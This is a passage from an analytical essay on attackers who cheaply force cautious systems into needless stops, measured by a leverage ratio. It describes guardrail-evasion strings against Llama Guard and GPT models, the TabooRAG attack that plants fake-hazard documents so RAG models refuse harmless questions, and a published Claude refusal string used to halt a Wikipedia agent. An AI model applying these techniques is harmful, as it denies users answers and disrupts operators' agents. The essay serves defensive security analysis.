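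| Only its responses to queries | GPT-3.5 | 15.5% to 52.7% |
| Only its responses to queries | GPT-4o | 12.0% to 15.5% |
| A string prepared on Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |

At a success rate of 15.5% instead of 98.8%, the same break-in produces about a sixth as many refusals, so each refusal costs the attacker about six times as much. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's resistance to step-by-step reasoning, which is doubtful because GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage before it answers.

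They also tested existing defences against manipulated text, and the results look similar to those in the flat case. The attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time, and two of the defences cut the guardrail's detection of unsafe requests to below 30% and raised its false-alarm rate above 10%.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the GPT figures are out of date. The Llama Guard 3 weakness still affects anyone running the original version.

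### When preparation costs cents

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TabooRAG, an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model, which answers from them. Some collections, such as Wikipedia, accept public contributions, so an attacker can add documents without breaking in. The attacker adds one document for each question they want to block. The document contains no instructions to the model, but it makes the subject of a harmless question look legally or physically risky, and the model then declines to answer.

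The attacker never queries the target system. A language model drafts the document, and the attacker tests it on substitutes, a search tool and a second model that the attacker can use freely. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote the documents and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the substitute model. Li and colleagues then tried the finished documents on nine models, with 200 questions from each of three public question sets. They included only questions that the model could answer without the attack, and counted any refusal or failure to answer as a success for the attacker. To screen new documents, they used the filter in the table, Prompt-Guard, a small Meta model built to detect planted instructions.

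| Question set | GPT-5.2, no filter | GPT-5.2, filter | Mean of nine models, no filter | Mean of nine models, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 76.3% | 73.1% | 68.3% | 66.1% |
| MS MARCO | 68.5% | 67.8% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| HotpotQA | 94.5% | 76.0% | 72.9% | 63.5% |

Across combinations of model and question set, TabooRAG's success rate ranged from 46.0% to 94.5% before filtering and from 45.2% to 80.7% after it. The filter did much more against an older attack that hides an explicit instruction to refuse inside a fake safety warning. On HotpotQA, that attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 87.7% to zero. The filter therefore sharply raised the trigger cost of the older attack. But k is the lowest cost of any attack that still works, so the filter raised k only to the cost of TabooRAG.

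Triggering a fallback costs an attacker little. Preparing a document took about nine model calls and 17,241 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text). An earlier attack, which repeatedly queries the target to find a disruptive string by trial and error, took 3,913 calls and about 3.5 million tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the document costs 17 cents and the earlier attack costs $35. With a 76.3% success rate on Natural Questions, the document attack costs about 23 cents for each question blocked on GPT-5.2, and one document may block everyone who asks that question.

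The attacking model saved some effort by keeping a list of approaches that had worked on the substitute and trying them first on similar questions. This cut the average number of drafting rounds from 18.8 to 7.3. Without the list, success against GPT-5.2 fell from 76.3% to 46.3%. A weaker attacking model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, blocked 65.7% of questions when it started without a list and 74.1% when it started with one that GPT-5.2 had compiled on a different question set.

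The substitute doesn't have to resemble the target. Documents that the attacker had tested only on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2, whereas Zhang and colleagues' strings hardly transferred to GPT-4o. This is probably because a string of near-nonsense exploits the quirks of one model, while a plausible hazard triggers caution that developers train into all of them. Li and colleagues call this shared caution alignment homogeneity, and they found in further tests that models from different developers tended to refuse the same questions. Someone who switches to another company's chatbot after a refusal may well be refused again.

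Raising the threshold would help little here, because a fake hazard notice resembles a real one. When Li and colleagues added a second check on each refusal, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 76.3% to 75.9%, since the document had given a sensible reason to refuse. A fake-news detector cut the rate to 53.7% on Natural Questions but made almost no difference on MS MARCO.

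The measured costs leave out the effort of getting each document into the collection and keeping it there, which is probably the attacker's main burden in practice. Li and colleagues built their test systems from public datasets and didn't plant documents on a live site, where a moderator might delete them within an hour. The attack also scales less well than the string in a template, because blocking 10,000 different questions would take 10,000 documents. The tokens would cost only about $1,700, but so many uploads might attract attention. The system may also fail to retrieve a document if users word the question differently. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the questions, the attack's success rate on MS MARCO dropped from 68.5% to 43.8%, though it barely changed on the other datasets.

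TabooRAG is the most current of these results because its targets include models from late 2025 and 2026. Nobody has yet shown that it works against a public service.

### A stop signal in the public documentation

For a time, one way to make Claude refuse took almost no effort. Since Claude 4, Anthropic has run classifiers that can cut off a reply partway through. Developers need to test that their software handles this, so the 2025 version of *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, included a fixed string of characters that always triggered such a refusal. Testers of antivirus software use a harmless file called EICAR in the same way.

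Anyone could copy the string from the page and leave it where Claude would read it. The security writer Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists shared documents, program logs and group chats among the possible places, and notes that it has been seen in malware. Many applications resend the whole conversation to Claude at every turn, so in those Claude kept refusing until somebody removed the string.

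In early 2026 a Wikipedia editor posted the string on the talk page of TomWikiAssist, an AI agent built on Claude that had been editing the encyclopedia without approval. The agent later published its own account, *The Refusal String Attack* (2026). According to the account, every scheduled session that fetched the page stopped without an error message, and the agent's operators took twelve hours to find the cause. Removing the Wikipedia task didn't help, because the string was already in the agent's saved context. The agent's account is weak evidence on its own, but The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* also reports that the string silenced the bot, and Gizmodo reports that an editor used it.

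By the formula, the trigger cost was about a minute of the editor's time. The editor had nothing to prepare because Anthropic had published the string, needed only the ability to edit a public page, and faced little risk of a penalty for stopping a bot that was breaking the site's rules. The one post also stopped several sessions. The remaining difficulty was getting Claude to read the string in a form that worked. The blogger Aphyr, who put the string on every page of his site to deter AI-generated spam, found in *Blocking Claude* that Claude ignored it in some positions and often read a stored copy of a page instead of the current one.

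Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched this behaviour by May 2026, and that month's version of Anthropic's documentation page *Streaming refusals* no longer includes the string. While the string worked, changing the caution threshold would not have helped, since Anthropic had designed it to trigger a refusal every time. But the fix was easy, because real dangers don't come with a test string attached and Anthropic could disable it without missing any of them. A developer who taught a model to ignore hazard notices in order to defeat TabooRAG would also make it miss real dangers.

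Anthropic now advises developers to retry refused requests on a different Claude model. This should make a fallback harder to trigger for an attacker whose method works on only one model, since the attacker now has to trigger it on both. It should help less against documents like those of Li and colleagues, which worked on models from several companies. A retry also gives a dangerous request a second chance to be answered, so some of the protection against forced fallbacks may again come with more missed dangers.

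## Leverage: the loss an attacker causes per unit spent

The attacker's leverage is F/k, where F is the cost of a false fallback and k is the cost of triggering one. If a false fallback costs its victims £4,400 and the attacker spends £110 to trigger it, the leverage is 40, so each pound the attacker spends causes £40 of damage.

The loss and the attacker's spending have to cover the same set of stops. In the attack by Li and colleagues, a document that cost about 23 cents to prepare made a model refuse one question for everybody who asked it. If each refusal wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time (an invented figure), the leverage is a little over 4 when one person asks the question. When 100 people ask it, the same 23 cents causes $100 of loss, and the leverage is about 430. Both leverage figures are too high, because they leave out the cost of getting the document into the collection.

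An attacker who uses a fixed budget B to do as much damage as possible causes a loss of B × F/k, where F/k is the leverage. This holds only while the system still has running time left to lose.

### How much stopping a budget buys

Suppose the attacker can spend B over a period of length T, and each stop lasts for a time d. Money alone would pay for B/k stops. But nobody can stop a system that is already standing still, so the period has room for only T/d stops. The number of forced stops, N, is therefore

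N = the smaller of B/k and T/d

rounded down to a whole number. The victims lose N × F, and the system stands still for a share N × d/T of the period. The total stopping that a given attacker can force in a given period is the system's exploitable paralysis.

Suppose somebody attacks a company's payment agent for 30 days, or 720 hours. Each stop lasts two hours, costs the victims £4,400 and costs the attacker £110 (all these figures are invented). The attacker can cause at most 360 stops in that time.

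| Attacker's budget | Forced stops | Share of the month halted | Loss to victims | Loss per pound of budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1,100 | 10 | 3% | £44,000 | £40 |
| £11,000 | 100 | 28% | £440,000 | £40 |
| £39,600 | 360 | 100% | £1,584,000 | £40 |
| £100,000 | 360 | 100% | £1,584,000 | £16 |

Leverage stops mattering once an attacker can spend k × T/d, which is £39,600 here, because that keeps the agent down all month and more money can't stop it any further. Small changes in k don't matter to a rich attacker. If the company doubled the trigger cost to £220, an attacker with £100,000 could still halt the agent all month for £79,200. The company would have to raise k above B × d/T, about £278, to prevent this attacker from doing so.

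Shortening the stops reduces the loss from an attacker with a small budget but can increase the loss from one with a large budget, because each stop includes a fixed restart cost. Suppose F, at £4,400, consists of £400 for the restart and £2,000 for each of two hours of standstill. If the company learns to restart in one hour, F falls to £2,400. An attacker with £11,000 still forces 100 stops, but they now cost the company £240,000 instead of £440,000. An attacker with £100,000, however, can now force 720 stops in a month instead of 360, and the loss rises from £1.58 million to £1.73 million because the company pays for twice as many restarts. Against that attacker, the company would lose less by leaving the agent off all month, which would cost £1.44 million plus a single restart.

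The formula treats F and k as constants and assumes that the attacker strikes again as soon as the system restarts. In practice, each forced stop gives the operator another chance to spot a pattern or trace the sender, so the trigger cost tends to rise with N. The formula's result is therefore more often an upper limit than a forecast.

### Similar ratios in other fields

Blockchain designers have used a very similar ratio for years. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. On some blockchains, including Ethereum, people called validators put down a deposit and earn rewards for confirming new entries. A validator may be willing to lose some reward to make others lose more. Video-game players call this sort of behaviour griefing. Buterin (2018), in *Discouragement Attacks*, says a system has a griefing factor of N if an attacker can sacrifice $1 to cause $N of losses to the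 other participants.

*An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* (George, 2023) illustrates the griefing factor with two players, Alice and Bob, who each choose between two moves, A and B. Neither can do better by choosing B. But if Alice expects Bob to choose A, she can still choose B, which leaves her $1 worse off and Bob $2 worse off, a griefing factor of 2.

The griefing factor differs from leverage in two ways. It counts only losses to other participants in the system, whereas F includes losses to bystanders. It also divides by the attacker's net loss inside the system, whereas k is what the attacker spends. Buterin describes a simple blockchain in which validators share a fixed pot of rewards. Attackers who control just over half of the validators ignore messages from the rest. The others earn nothing and eventually leave, so the attackers' share rises from about half the pot to all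 of it. Buterin sets the griefing factor to infinity because the attack costs the attackers nothing. In a leverage calculation, their extra income would count toward v, the attacker's gain, and wouldn't affect k.

Buterin's remedy is to make attackers share the damage. If the system pays each validator less whenever fewer validators sign, attackers who silence others also cut their own income, and the factor for attackers with half the validators falls to between 2 and 3. Other blockchain systems require a deposit. On some curated lists, for example, anyone can delay a new entry by challenging it, but they lose the deposit if the challenge fails. This is close to charging for a forced fallback. A cautious system could charge for false alarms in the same way, but an airport that required a deposit from witnesses would also get fewer honest reports.

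A designer often can't tell whom to penalize. On Ethereum, a message can be missing from the next block because a validator sent it late or because the validator assembling the block left it out. The software can't distinguish these cases, so it has to apply the same penalties to both. George shows that the griefing factors of the two acts are reciprocals, so at least one of them is 1 or more. A company that fined suppliers whose emails set off its fraud alarm would have a similar problem, because an attacker could get a supplier fined by forging its emails.

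In some attacks on websites, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers and forges the return address, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. Network engineers describe these attacks by their bandwidth amplification factor, the number of bytes that reach the victim for each byte the attacker sends. The factor measures traffic, so it affects leverage only through k. A factor of 50 makes flooding a site much cheaper, but the same flood might close a small shop's website and go unnoticed at a large cloud company.

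In missile defence, the cost-exchange ratio is what the defender pays to counter one more weapon, divided by what the attacker pays to add it. If a defender fires a £1 million interceptor at a £20,000 drone (invented prices), the ratio is 50. The £1 million pays for a defence that worked, whereas F is the loss from an unnecessary precaution. The ratio also leaves out the damage the drone would have done, so a defender may still be right to fire at a ratio of 50 if the drone is heading for a power station.

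| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leverage (F/k) | Everybody's loss from one needless stop | The attacker's expected cost of causing it |
| Griefing factor | Other participants' losses | The attacker's own net loss inside the system |
| Bandwidth amplification factor | Bytes that reach the victim | Bytes the attacker sends |
| Cost-exchange ratio | The defender's cost of countering one more weapon | The attacker's cost of adding it |

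### The case for the ratio and its weak points

The main argument for ratios like these is that a designer can calculate them without knowing the attacker's motive. George makes it for blockchains, where attackers often have interests outside the system and some would accept small losses just to annoy people. Nobody can list all those motives in advance, but the griefing factor is calculated from the payoffs inside the system, so a designer can find the most damaging strategies and weaken them before anybody tries them.

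The argument carries over to cautious systems only in part, because k depends on the attacker's means, which also matter on blockchains. In Buterin's modified system, a minority that attacks by going offline reaches a factor of at most 1, compared with 2 to 3 for attackers with half the validators. A designer can deal with this by calculating leverage separately for a few types of attacker, such as a prankster, a criminal group and a government, without knowing what any of them want.

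Low leverage limits the damage that any given motive can lead to. An attacker who wants to profit acts only if the gain v is at least k, the cost of the attack. If leverage is at most 10, k is at least a tenth of the victims' loss F, so nobody would profit from a stop that costs its victims £1 million unless it was worth at least £100,000 to them. More generally, if leverage is at most L, then F is at most L × v for any profitable attack. To limit damage, the designer therefore also needs an upper bound on v, as George acknowledges. The designer may be able to find one for a competitor by estimating its extra sales, but this is much harder for a government at war.

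Leverage is a poor guide to which systems people will attack, because it leaves out v. Suppose a bidder can stop a rival's bidding agent during an auction. The stop costs the bidder £1,000 and the rival £5,000, so the leverage is only 5, but winning the auction is worth £50,000 to the bidder. Now suppose a prankster can stop a library's chatbot for £1 and waste £2,000 of other people's time. The leverage is 2,000, but nobody has much reason to do it. The better number for predicting attacks is v − k, which is £49,000 for the bidder and probably negative for most potential pranksters. (I.e. all these figures are invented.)

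Leverage does predict the behaviour of people who enjoy doing harm. George models them by giving each person a limit, λ, and assuming that they act once the griefing factor reaches it. Applied to leverage, the condition is F/k ≥ λ, or k ≤ F/λ, so such a person behaves as if v were F/λ. Someone with a limit of 4, for example, would pay up to £25 to make others lose £100. Someone with a limit of 1 would pay up to £100, and for them the value of an attack is F − k.

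F − k also measures what some rivals gain from an attack even if they feel no spite. If two companies are in a price war and the first to run out of money loses, then spending £1 million to cost the other £3 million improves the attacker's relative position by £2 million. Spending £1 to cost the other £3 has the same ratio but would matter much less. F − k measures this gain only if the whole loss falls on the rival, because losses to customers don't help the attacker win.

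A designer can lower leverage by reducing F, the loss from a false stop, or by raising k, the attacker's cost, but the two changes deter different attackers. A higher k deters every attacker who weighs costs. A lower F makes the attack less attractive to people who want to do harm and to extortionists, who charge more when a stop causes a larger loss. It doesn't deter the bidder, who wins the auction whether the rival loses £5,000 or £500.

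Another weakness is that leverage is the same for an attacker with £100 as for one with £5 million. In an invented example covering 30 days, a customer-service chatbot loses £1,000 per one-hour stop, and k is £1. A port's cargo system loses £10 million per one-day stop, and k is £1 million.

| | Chatbot | Port |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leverage | 1,000 | 10 |
| Loss to an attacker with £100 | £100,000 | £0 |
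| Loss to an attacker with £5 million | £720,000 | £50 million |

The chatbot's leverage is a hundred times the port's, but against the richer attacker the port loses about 70 times as much as the chatbot. One stop might bankrupt the port, even though its leverage is only 10. Few people have £1 million to spend on sabotage, so the port may never face such an attack, but leverage doesn't account for how many attackers have the money. To decide how much to insure or how large a reserve to keep, an operator needs N × F for each plausible attacker and a guess at how likely that attacker is.

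When k is close to zero, leverage is huge and very sensitive to guesses about k. The Wikipedia editor who silenced an AI agent with a published test string spent about a minute on it. Valuing that minute at 10p instead of 30p triples the leverage but makes no practical difference to the agent's operators. Money no longer limits the attacker at such prices, so the loss if the system never runs, F × T/d, is a more useful figure. The actual loss can still be much lower, since few people want to stop a given system all month.

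F and k may also be measured in different units. On a blockchain, both sides' losses are in the same coin, and in George's figures for Ethereum the size of the reward cancels out. Elsewhere, F may consist of delayed trains or postponed operations, and k may include the risk of prison. Somebody has to convert these into money, and any error in the conversion carries over into the ratio. The problem is smaller within a single system, because minutes of delay per pound spent are enough to show which of two ways of attacking the same railway is more dangerous, without putting a price on a minute.

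### The Polish train stops

Polish trains carry radios that apply the brakes when they receive an emergency signal called radio-stop. On 25 and 26 August 2023, somebody sent the signal without authorisation and stopped 20 trains. According to Gizmodo's *Poland’s Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack*, service resumed within hours. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik estimated that the necessary equipment cost $30.

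TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reported that by 1 p.m. on 29 August, further signals had stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions and delayed them by an average of 7 minutes. The delays total 175 train-minutes. Two days earlier, police in the eastern city of Białystok had arrested two men over unauthorised signals, one of them a serving police officer, according to Reuters (2023).

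Calculating the leverage on 29 August requires a price for a train-minute. One rough source is *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report on railway crisis management by NIK, the Polish audit office. It describes a software fault on 17 March 2022 that delayed trains by a total of 128,579 minutes. The company that runs the tracks, PKP PLK, paid train operators 556,499 zloty in compensation, or about 4.3 zloty per minute of delay, though part of the money was probably for the 457 trains cancelled because of the fault. At that price, the 175 train-minutes cost about 760 zloty, or $190 at 4 zloty to the dollar.

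Compensation to train operators does not include the value of passengers' lost time. If each train carried 100 people who valued their time at $10 an hour (both figures are invented), the passengers lost about $2,900, which brings the total loss to $3,100.

The attackers' cost is just as uncertain. Nobody has published how many people sent the signals that day. If each region had its own sender, the equipment cost $120, or $2.40 per day if they used it on 50 different days. If each sender faced a 2% chance of a penalty equivalent to $20,000, the expected penalties add $1,600. The 50 days and the penalty figures are again invented.

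| Loss counted | Equipment used once ($120) | Equipment used on 50 days ($2.40) | Equipment and penalties ($1,720) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train operators only ($190) | 1.6 | 79 | 0.1 |
| Train operators and passengers ($3,100) | 26 | 1,300 | 1.8 |

The leverage of the same morning of stops therefore ranges from 0.1 to 1,300, depending on what one counts. The table also leaves out police and security service work, and any fear the signals caused. A sender who broadcasts a Russian anthem probably wants attention more than delays, in which case v depended little on train-minutes.

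Courts punished people for sending the signals. The two men arrested in Białystok initially faced up to eight years in prison over signals on 27 August that had stopped, or could have stopped, 18 trains. TVN24's *Po sygnałach radio-stop pociągi nagle stawały. Sąd łagodzi kary* reports that the trial court sentenced one to two years and the other to eighteen months. An appeal court reduced this to a year in prison for one man and a fine of 16,000 zloty for the other, who had helped to establish the facts. The fine alone was more than a hundred times the price of the equipment.

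### Nearly 2,000 signals in under four years

Gizmodo called the August standstill unprecedented, but unauthorised signals were already routine. NIK counted them from 2020 onwards.

| Period | Unauthorised signals | Total delay (minutes) | Delay per signal (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 488 | 495 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 440 | 1,785 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 482 | 560 | 1.2 |
| January to September 2023 | 561 | 1,494 | 2.7 |

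So Poland averaged more than one unauthorised signal a day long before the story made international news. Some may not have been attacks, since PKP PLK also asked train operators to explain unjustified signals sent by their own staff. In all, 1,971 signals delayed trains by 4,334 minutes. The software fault of March 2022 caused about 30 times as much delay in roughly a day.

The totals imply that the 20 trains lost at most 66 minutes each on average, although press reports that service resumed "within hours" after the first weekend could suggest longer stops. NIK's total for nine months of 2023 is 1,494 minutes, and the stops on 29 August account for 175 of them. Dividing the remaining 1,319 minutes among the 20 trains gives the upper limit of 66, which assumes that no other signal delayed any train in those months.

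The delays were short because the railway had a quick way to check the alarm. Ireneusz Merchel, then head of PKP PLK, told Radio Kraków that the dispatcher and the driver contact each other at once, and that if the signal was not genuine the trains move on within minutes. The procedure doesn't make the signal harder to fake, so k stays the same, but it reduces F by shortening d. The attackers were far from the limit at which shorter stops would have backfired, because two signals a day, each causing under three minutes of delay, took up a tiny fraction of the railway's running time.

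The figures also show that a low trigger cost is a poor guide to the number of attacks. Anyone in a country of nearly 40 million people could stop a train for about the price of a pair of shoes. Hardly anybody did, probably because hardly anybody gains from it. F/k alone would have ranked the signal among the railway's worst problems, but N × F put it far behind a single software fault.

That assessment depends on the stops being harmless, which is in dispute. PKP PLK said in August 2023 that passengers had been in no danger, and the court in Białystok found no serious material damage. But in April 2025, police and the internal security agency (ABW) caught a man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, and ABW (2025) said he had risked a large-scale disaster. If even one stop in 10,000 led to a serious accident, such accidents would make up nearly all of the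 expected loss per stop, and a price per train-minute would not include them.

### What has changed since 2023

Poland has begun to replace the radio system, which should raise k. The infrastructure ministry told the speaker of parliament in a letter that the railway could switch off the old analogue signal completely only once a digital system, GSM-R, was running (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The project covers about 13,800 km of line, and the ministry couldn't give a completion date because PKP PLK and its contractor were still in mediation over the schedule. Meanwhile, PKP PLK was replacing 500 old radio sets and planned to study a version of the analogue signal that would be harder to imitate.

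The digital system went into full operation on the first lines, around Warsaw and Gdańsk, in December 2025. In *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026), PKP PLK announced an extension from February 2026 that would bring the total to about 1,500 km, and said the risk of unauthorised alarms was much lower under the new system. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the ministry expects the digital equipment to allow the stop signal to be encoded.

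The effect on k depends on what the attacker wants. Stopping trains on the main line from Warsaw to Gdańsk now takes a different and probably much more expensive method. But an attacker who doesn't care which train in Poland stops can use the same cheap equipment as before on a line that still has the analogue signal.

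## Whether a threshold tuned without attackers still fits once they arrive

Replacing a radio network takes years, but a designer can change a caution threshold in a minute, so the threshold is the obvious thing to adjust when somebody starts forcing fallbacks. Whether it needs adjusting depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. The alarms are still calibrated if the share that are genuine, say 1%, has not changed. The threshold is still optimal if it gives the lowest total loss. An attacker can ruin the calibration while barely changing which threshold is best.

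### An example without attackers

All the figures in this example are invented. A company's system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and one of them is dangerous. The system gives each case a suspicion score. Harmless cases have scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0, and dangerous cases have scores centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The system falls back whenever the score reaches x. A false fallback costs F = $100 and a missed danger costs M = $50,000. The expected loss per day is therefore

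9,999 × (chance that a harmless case scores x or more) × $100 + (chance that a dangerous case scores below x) × $50,000

Without attackers, the system should fall back when its score is at least 9,999 × 100/50,000, or about 20, times as probable in a dangerous case as in a safe one. With these two curves, a score of x is e^(3x − 4.5) times as probable in a dangerous case, and this ratio reaches 20 at x = 2.5. A case with that score has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, which matches the threshold t = F/(F + M).

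At a threshold of 2.5, about 62 harmless cases a day trigger a fallback, which costs $6,200. The system also misses 31% of dangers, which costs $15,400 a day on average. The total is about $21,600 a day, and any other threshold costs more.

Only 1.1% of the alarms are genuine, because harmless cases are so much more common than dangerous ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this problem well known in computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson thought nobody would care when the alarm went off.

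In the example, 1.1%, or one in 91, is the right share of genuine alarms. Responding to an alarm costs about $100 and prevents about $550 of harm on average. Axelsson's worry applies when people have to respond. He believed frequent false alarms would teach a security officer to ignore every alarm, and noted that the best time for burglars to defeat an alarm system is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could cause false alarms on purpose to create the same habit, but Axelsson's calculation includes only those from ordinary activity.

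### An attacker who spends the same amount every day

Suppose an attacker can fake any score for $2 times the score. The attacker will fake a score just high enough to reach the threshold x, so each forced fallback costs the attacker k = $2x, or $5 at a threshold of 2.5. If the attacker spends a fixed $1,000 a day, the company suffers 200 forced fallbacks and loses another $20,000 a day. Alarms rise from 63 to 263 a day, and the share that are genuine drops from 1.1% to 0.26%.

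The best threshold hardly moves.

| Threshold x | Ordinary false alarms | Missed dangers | Forced fallbacks | Total loss per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | $6,209 | $15,427 | $20,000 (200 stops) | $41,636 |
| 2.66 | $3,907 | $18,346 | $18,797 (188 stops) | $41,050 |
| 2.75 | $2,979 | $20,065 | $18,182 (182 stops) | $41,226 |
| 4 | $32 | $42,067 | $12,500 (125 stops) | $54,599 |

Raising the threshold x from 2.5 to about 2.66 gives the lowest total, but it saves less than $600 a day. The saving is small because a threshold should depend on what a small change in it would achieve, and here a small change achieves little. The increase makes each fake 6% more expensive, so the attacker can afford 12 fewer. The other 188 forced fallbacks happen at either threshold, so they give no reason to prefer one.

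Raising the threshold to restore calibration can leave a company worse off than having no fallback at all. Before the attack, about 0.23% of cases with scores between 2.5 and 2.6 were dangerous, just enough to justify a fallback. With 200 fakes a day in that band, the share drops to 0.017%, and under the rule tuned without attackers, the system should now ignore such cases. If the designer raises the threshold to 2.6, the attacker sends fakes that score 2.6, and the designer has the same reason to raise it again. Once the threshold reaches 4, the company loses $54,600 a day, compared with $50,000 with no fallback. This happens because the attacker chooses the fakes' scores in response to the threshold, while the designer treats the fakes as a fixed feature of certain scores.

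The share of alarms that are genuine still matters in deciding whether to have the fallback at all. At 0.26%, responding to an average alarm prevents about $132 of harm and costs $100, so the fallback is worth having. If the attacker forced more than about 284 stops a day, the share would fall below 0.2% and the company would lose less by switching the fallback off. Forcing that many stops would cost the attacker about $1,420 a day at a threshold of 2.5, or about $1,480 if the company moved the threshold to the best available value. This assumes that dangers would stay at one a day after the company switched the fallback off, which is doubtful if anyone is waiting for that.

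### An attacker who gives up when the price is too high

Suppose instead that the attacker gains $5.50 from each forced fallback and can spend up to $1,000 a day. At a threshold of 2.5, each stop costs the attacker $5, for a profit of 50 cents, so the attacker forces 200 a day. Just above 2.75, each stop costs more than it brings in, and the attacker gives up. The higher threshold raises the company's other losses from about $21,600 to $23,000 a day, because the system misses 40% of dangers instead of 31%. But it also prevents $20,000 a day in losses from forced fallbacks.

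At a threshold of 2.5, both attackers force 200 stops a day for $1,000, so the company can't tell from its alarm records which one it faces. To find out, it would have to change the threshold and see whether the attacks stop.

In *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) compared tuning a detector with decision theory, which ignores attackers' responses, and with game theory, which anticipates them. They found that firms usually lose less with game theory, because decision theory frequently over- or under-configures the detector. However, when the two approaches lead to sufficiently similar settings, firms lose the same or less with decision theory. Their 2004 article, *Configuration of Detection Software*, extends the comparison to fraud, tax and auditing software, and limits this exception to games in which both sides move at the same time.

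The example fits this pattern. The old setting (2.5) is close to the best one (2.66) against the attacker with a fixed budget, and ignoring that attacker costs the company only 1.4% of its daily loss. Ignoring the response of the attacker who wants a profit costs $18,600 a day.

But the firms in these two studies face hackers and fraudsters who want to avoid detection. A firm that expects attackers to trigger false alarms on purpose may have to move its threshold in the opposite direction.

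Cavusoglu and Raghunathan also point out that game theory requires figures for each user's gains and losses, which are hard to estimate, while decision theory needs only the probability of an attack. In the example, the figure that is hard to estimate is the attacker's gain of $5.50. If the attacker actually gains $6, a threshold just above 2.75 won't end the attack, and the company loses about $41,200 a day. That is slightly less than the $41,600 it would lose with no change, so a wrong guess does little harm during an attack. If nobody is attacking, the higher threshold wastes $1,400 a day. When the $5.50 guess is right, the higher threshold is worth keeping permanently if attacks happen on more than about 7% of days, since 7% of $20,000 is $1,400.

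Deterring the attacker costs the company more as the attacker's gain, v, rises. At v = $6, the threshold has to be 3 to deter the attack, which adds $4,700 a day to the company's other losses. At about $7.80, it has to be 3.9, and the system misses 82% of real dangers. Beyond that point, the company does better to set the threshold at 2.66 and accept the attack.

### An attacker who replays genuine signals

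In both cases so far, a higher threshold made danger signals harder to fake, but replaying real ones takes an attacker the same effort at any threshold.

Suppose each replay costs $5 and the attacker sends 200 a day. Replays have the same scores as real dangers, so about 69% of them succeed at a threshold of 2.5. Each day, the company has 138 forced fallbacks and loses $35,500 in total.

The system now responds to the same share of the 200 copies as of real dangers, at $100 per copy. Catching a real danger saves $50,000, but responding to the copies that come with it costs $20,000. The best threshold is therefore about 2.67, the same as if a missed danger cost only $30,000. Moving to it saves about $550 a day, but forced fallbacks drop only from 138 to 126, and the system misses 37% of real dangers instead of 31%.

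At 500 a day, replays do as much harm as the danger the fallback guards against, and no threshold does better than switching the fallback off. An attacker with $1,000 a day can afford that many if each replay costs $2.

### Most models assume that the attacker is hiding

Researchers have worked out optimal detector thresholds in some detail, but mostly for attackers who want to stay below them. A clear example is Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2016). They study a company with several computers, each with its own intrusion detector, and an attacker who knows all the thresholds and picks the set of computers that will do the most expected damage before anybody notices. With only one computer, the defender's loss in their model is

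D × f + C × FP(f)

Here D is the damage from an undetected attack, f is the probability that the detector misses it, C is the cost of investigating a false alarm, and FP(f) is the number of false alarms at the chosen sensitivity. The attacker's choices appear only in the first part. To cover an attacker who triggers the detector, the formula needs a third part for forced alarms, which would depend on the threshold and the attacker's budget. In the invented example, that part is the column for forced fallbacks.

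Laszka and colleagues prove that in an optimal defence of several computers, every computer is in at least one of the attacker's best sets of targets. If one weren't, the defender could make its detector less sensitive and have fewer false alarms without helping the attacker. The argument would be stronger if the attacker could also trigger false alarms on purpose, because an over-sensitive detector would make that easy even on a computer no intruder wanted to break into.

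Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, let the potential damage vary over the day. In their water network, an attacker who has taken over pressure sensors does the most damage when demand is high. With a false alarm counted as a loss of 8 units, the best fixed threshold detects an attack after six hours, and the defender loses about 182 units a day. If the threshold changes with demand, the defender accepts a detection delay of 23 hours until late morning, one hour from noon to mid-afternoon, and about three hours from then until late evening. The daily loss falls to 139 units, even though each change of threshold adds 10 units.

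This schedule would help an attacker who triggers false alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a false alarm as equally harmful at any hour, because in their model it only leads to an investigation. If an alarm also shut off the water, a false one would do the most harm at peak demand (highest F), when the schedule makes the detector easiest to set off (lowest k).

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) also explicitly assumes that the attacker acts only when there is something to hide. In its framework, the attacker tampers with sensors to cause missed detections, while the defender keeps false alarms below a fixed limit. The defender's best strategy doesn't depend on what the attacker does, and even knowing which sensors the attacker controls brings no advantage. Both results rely on that assumption. An attacker who also tampers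 with sensors in harmless situations could push false alarms over the limit.

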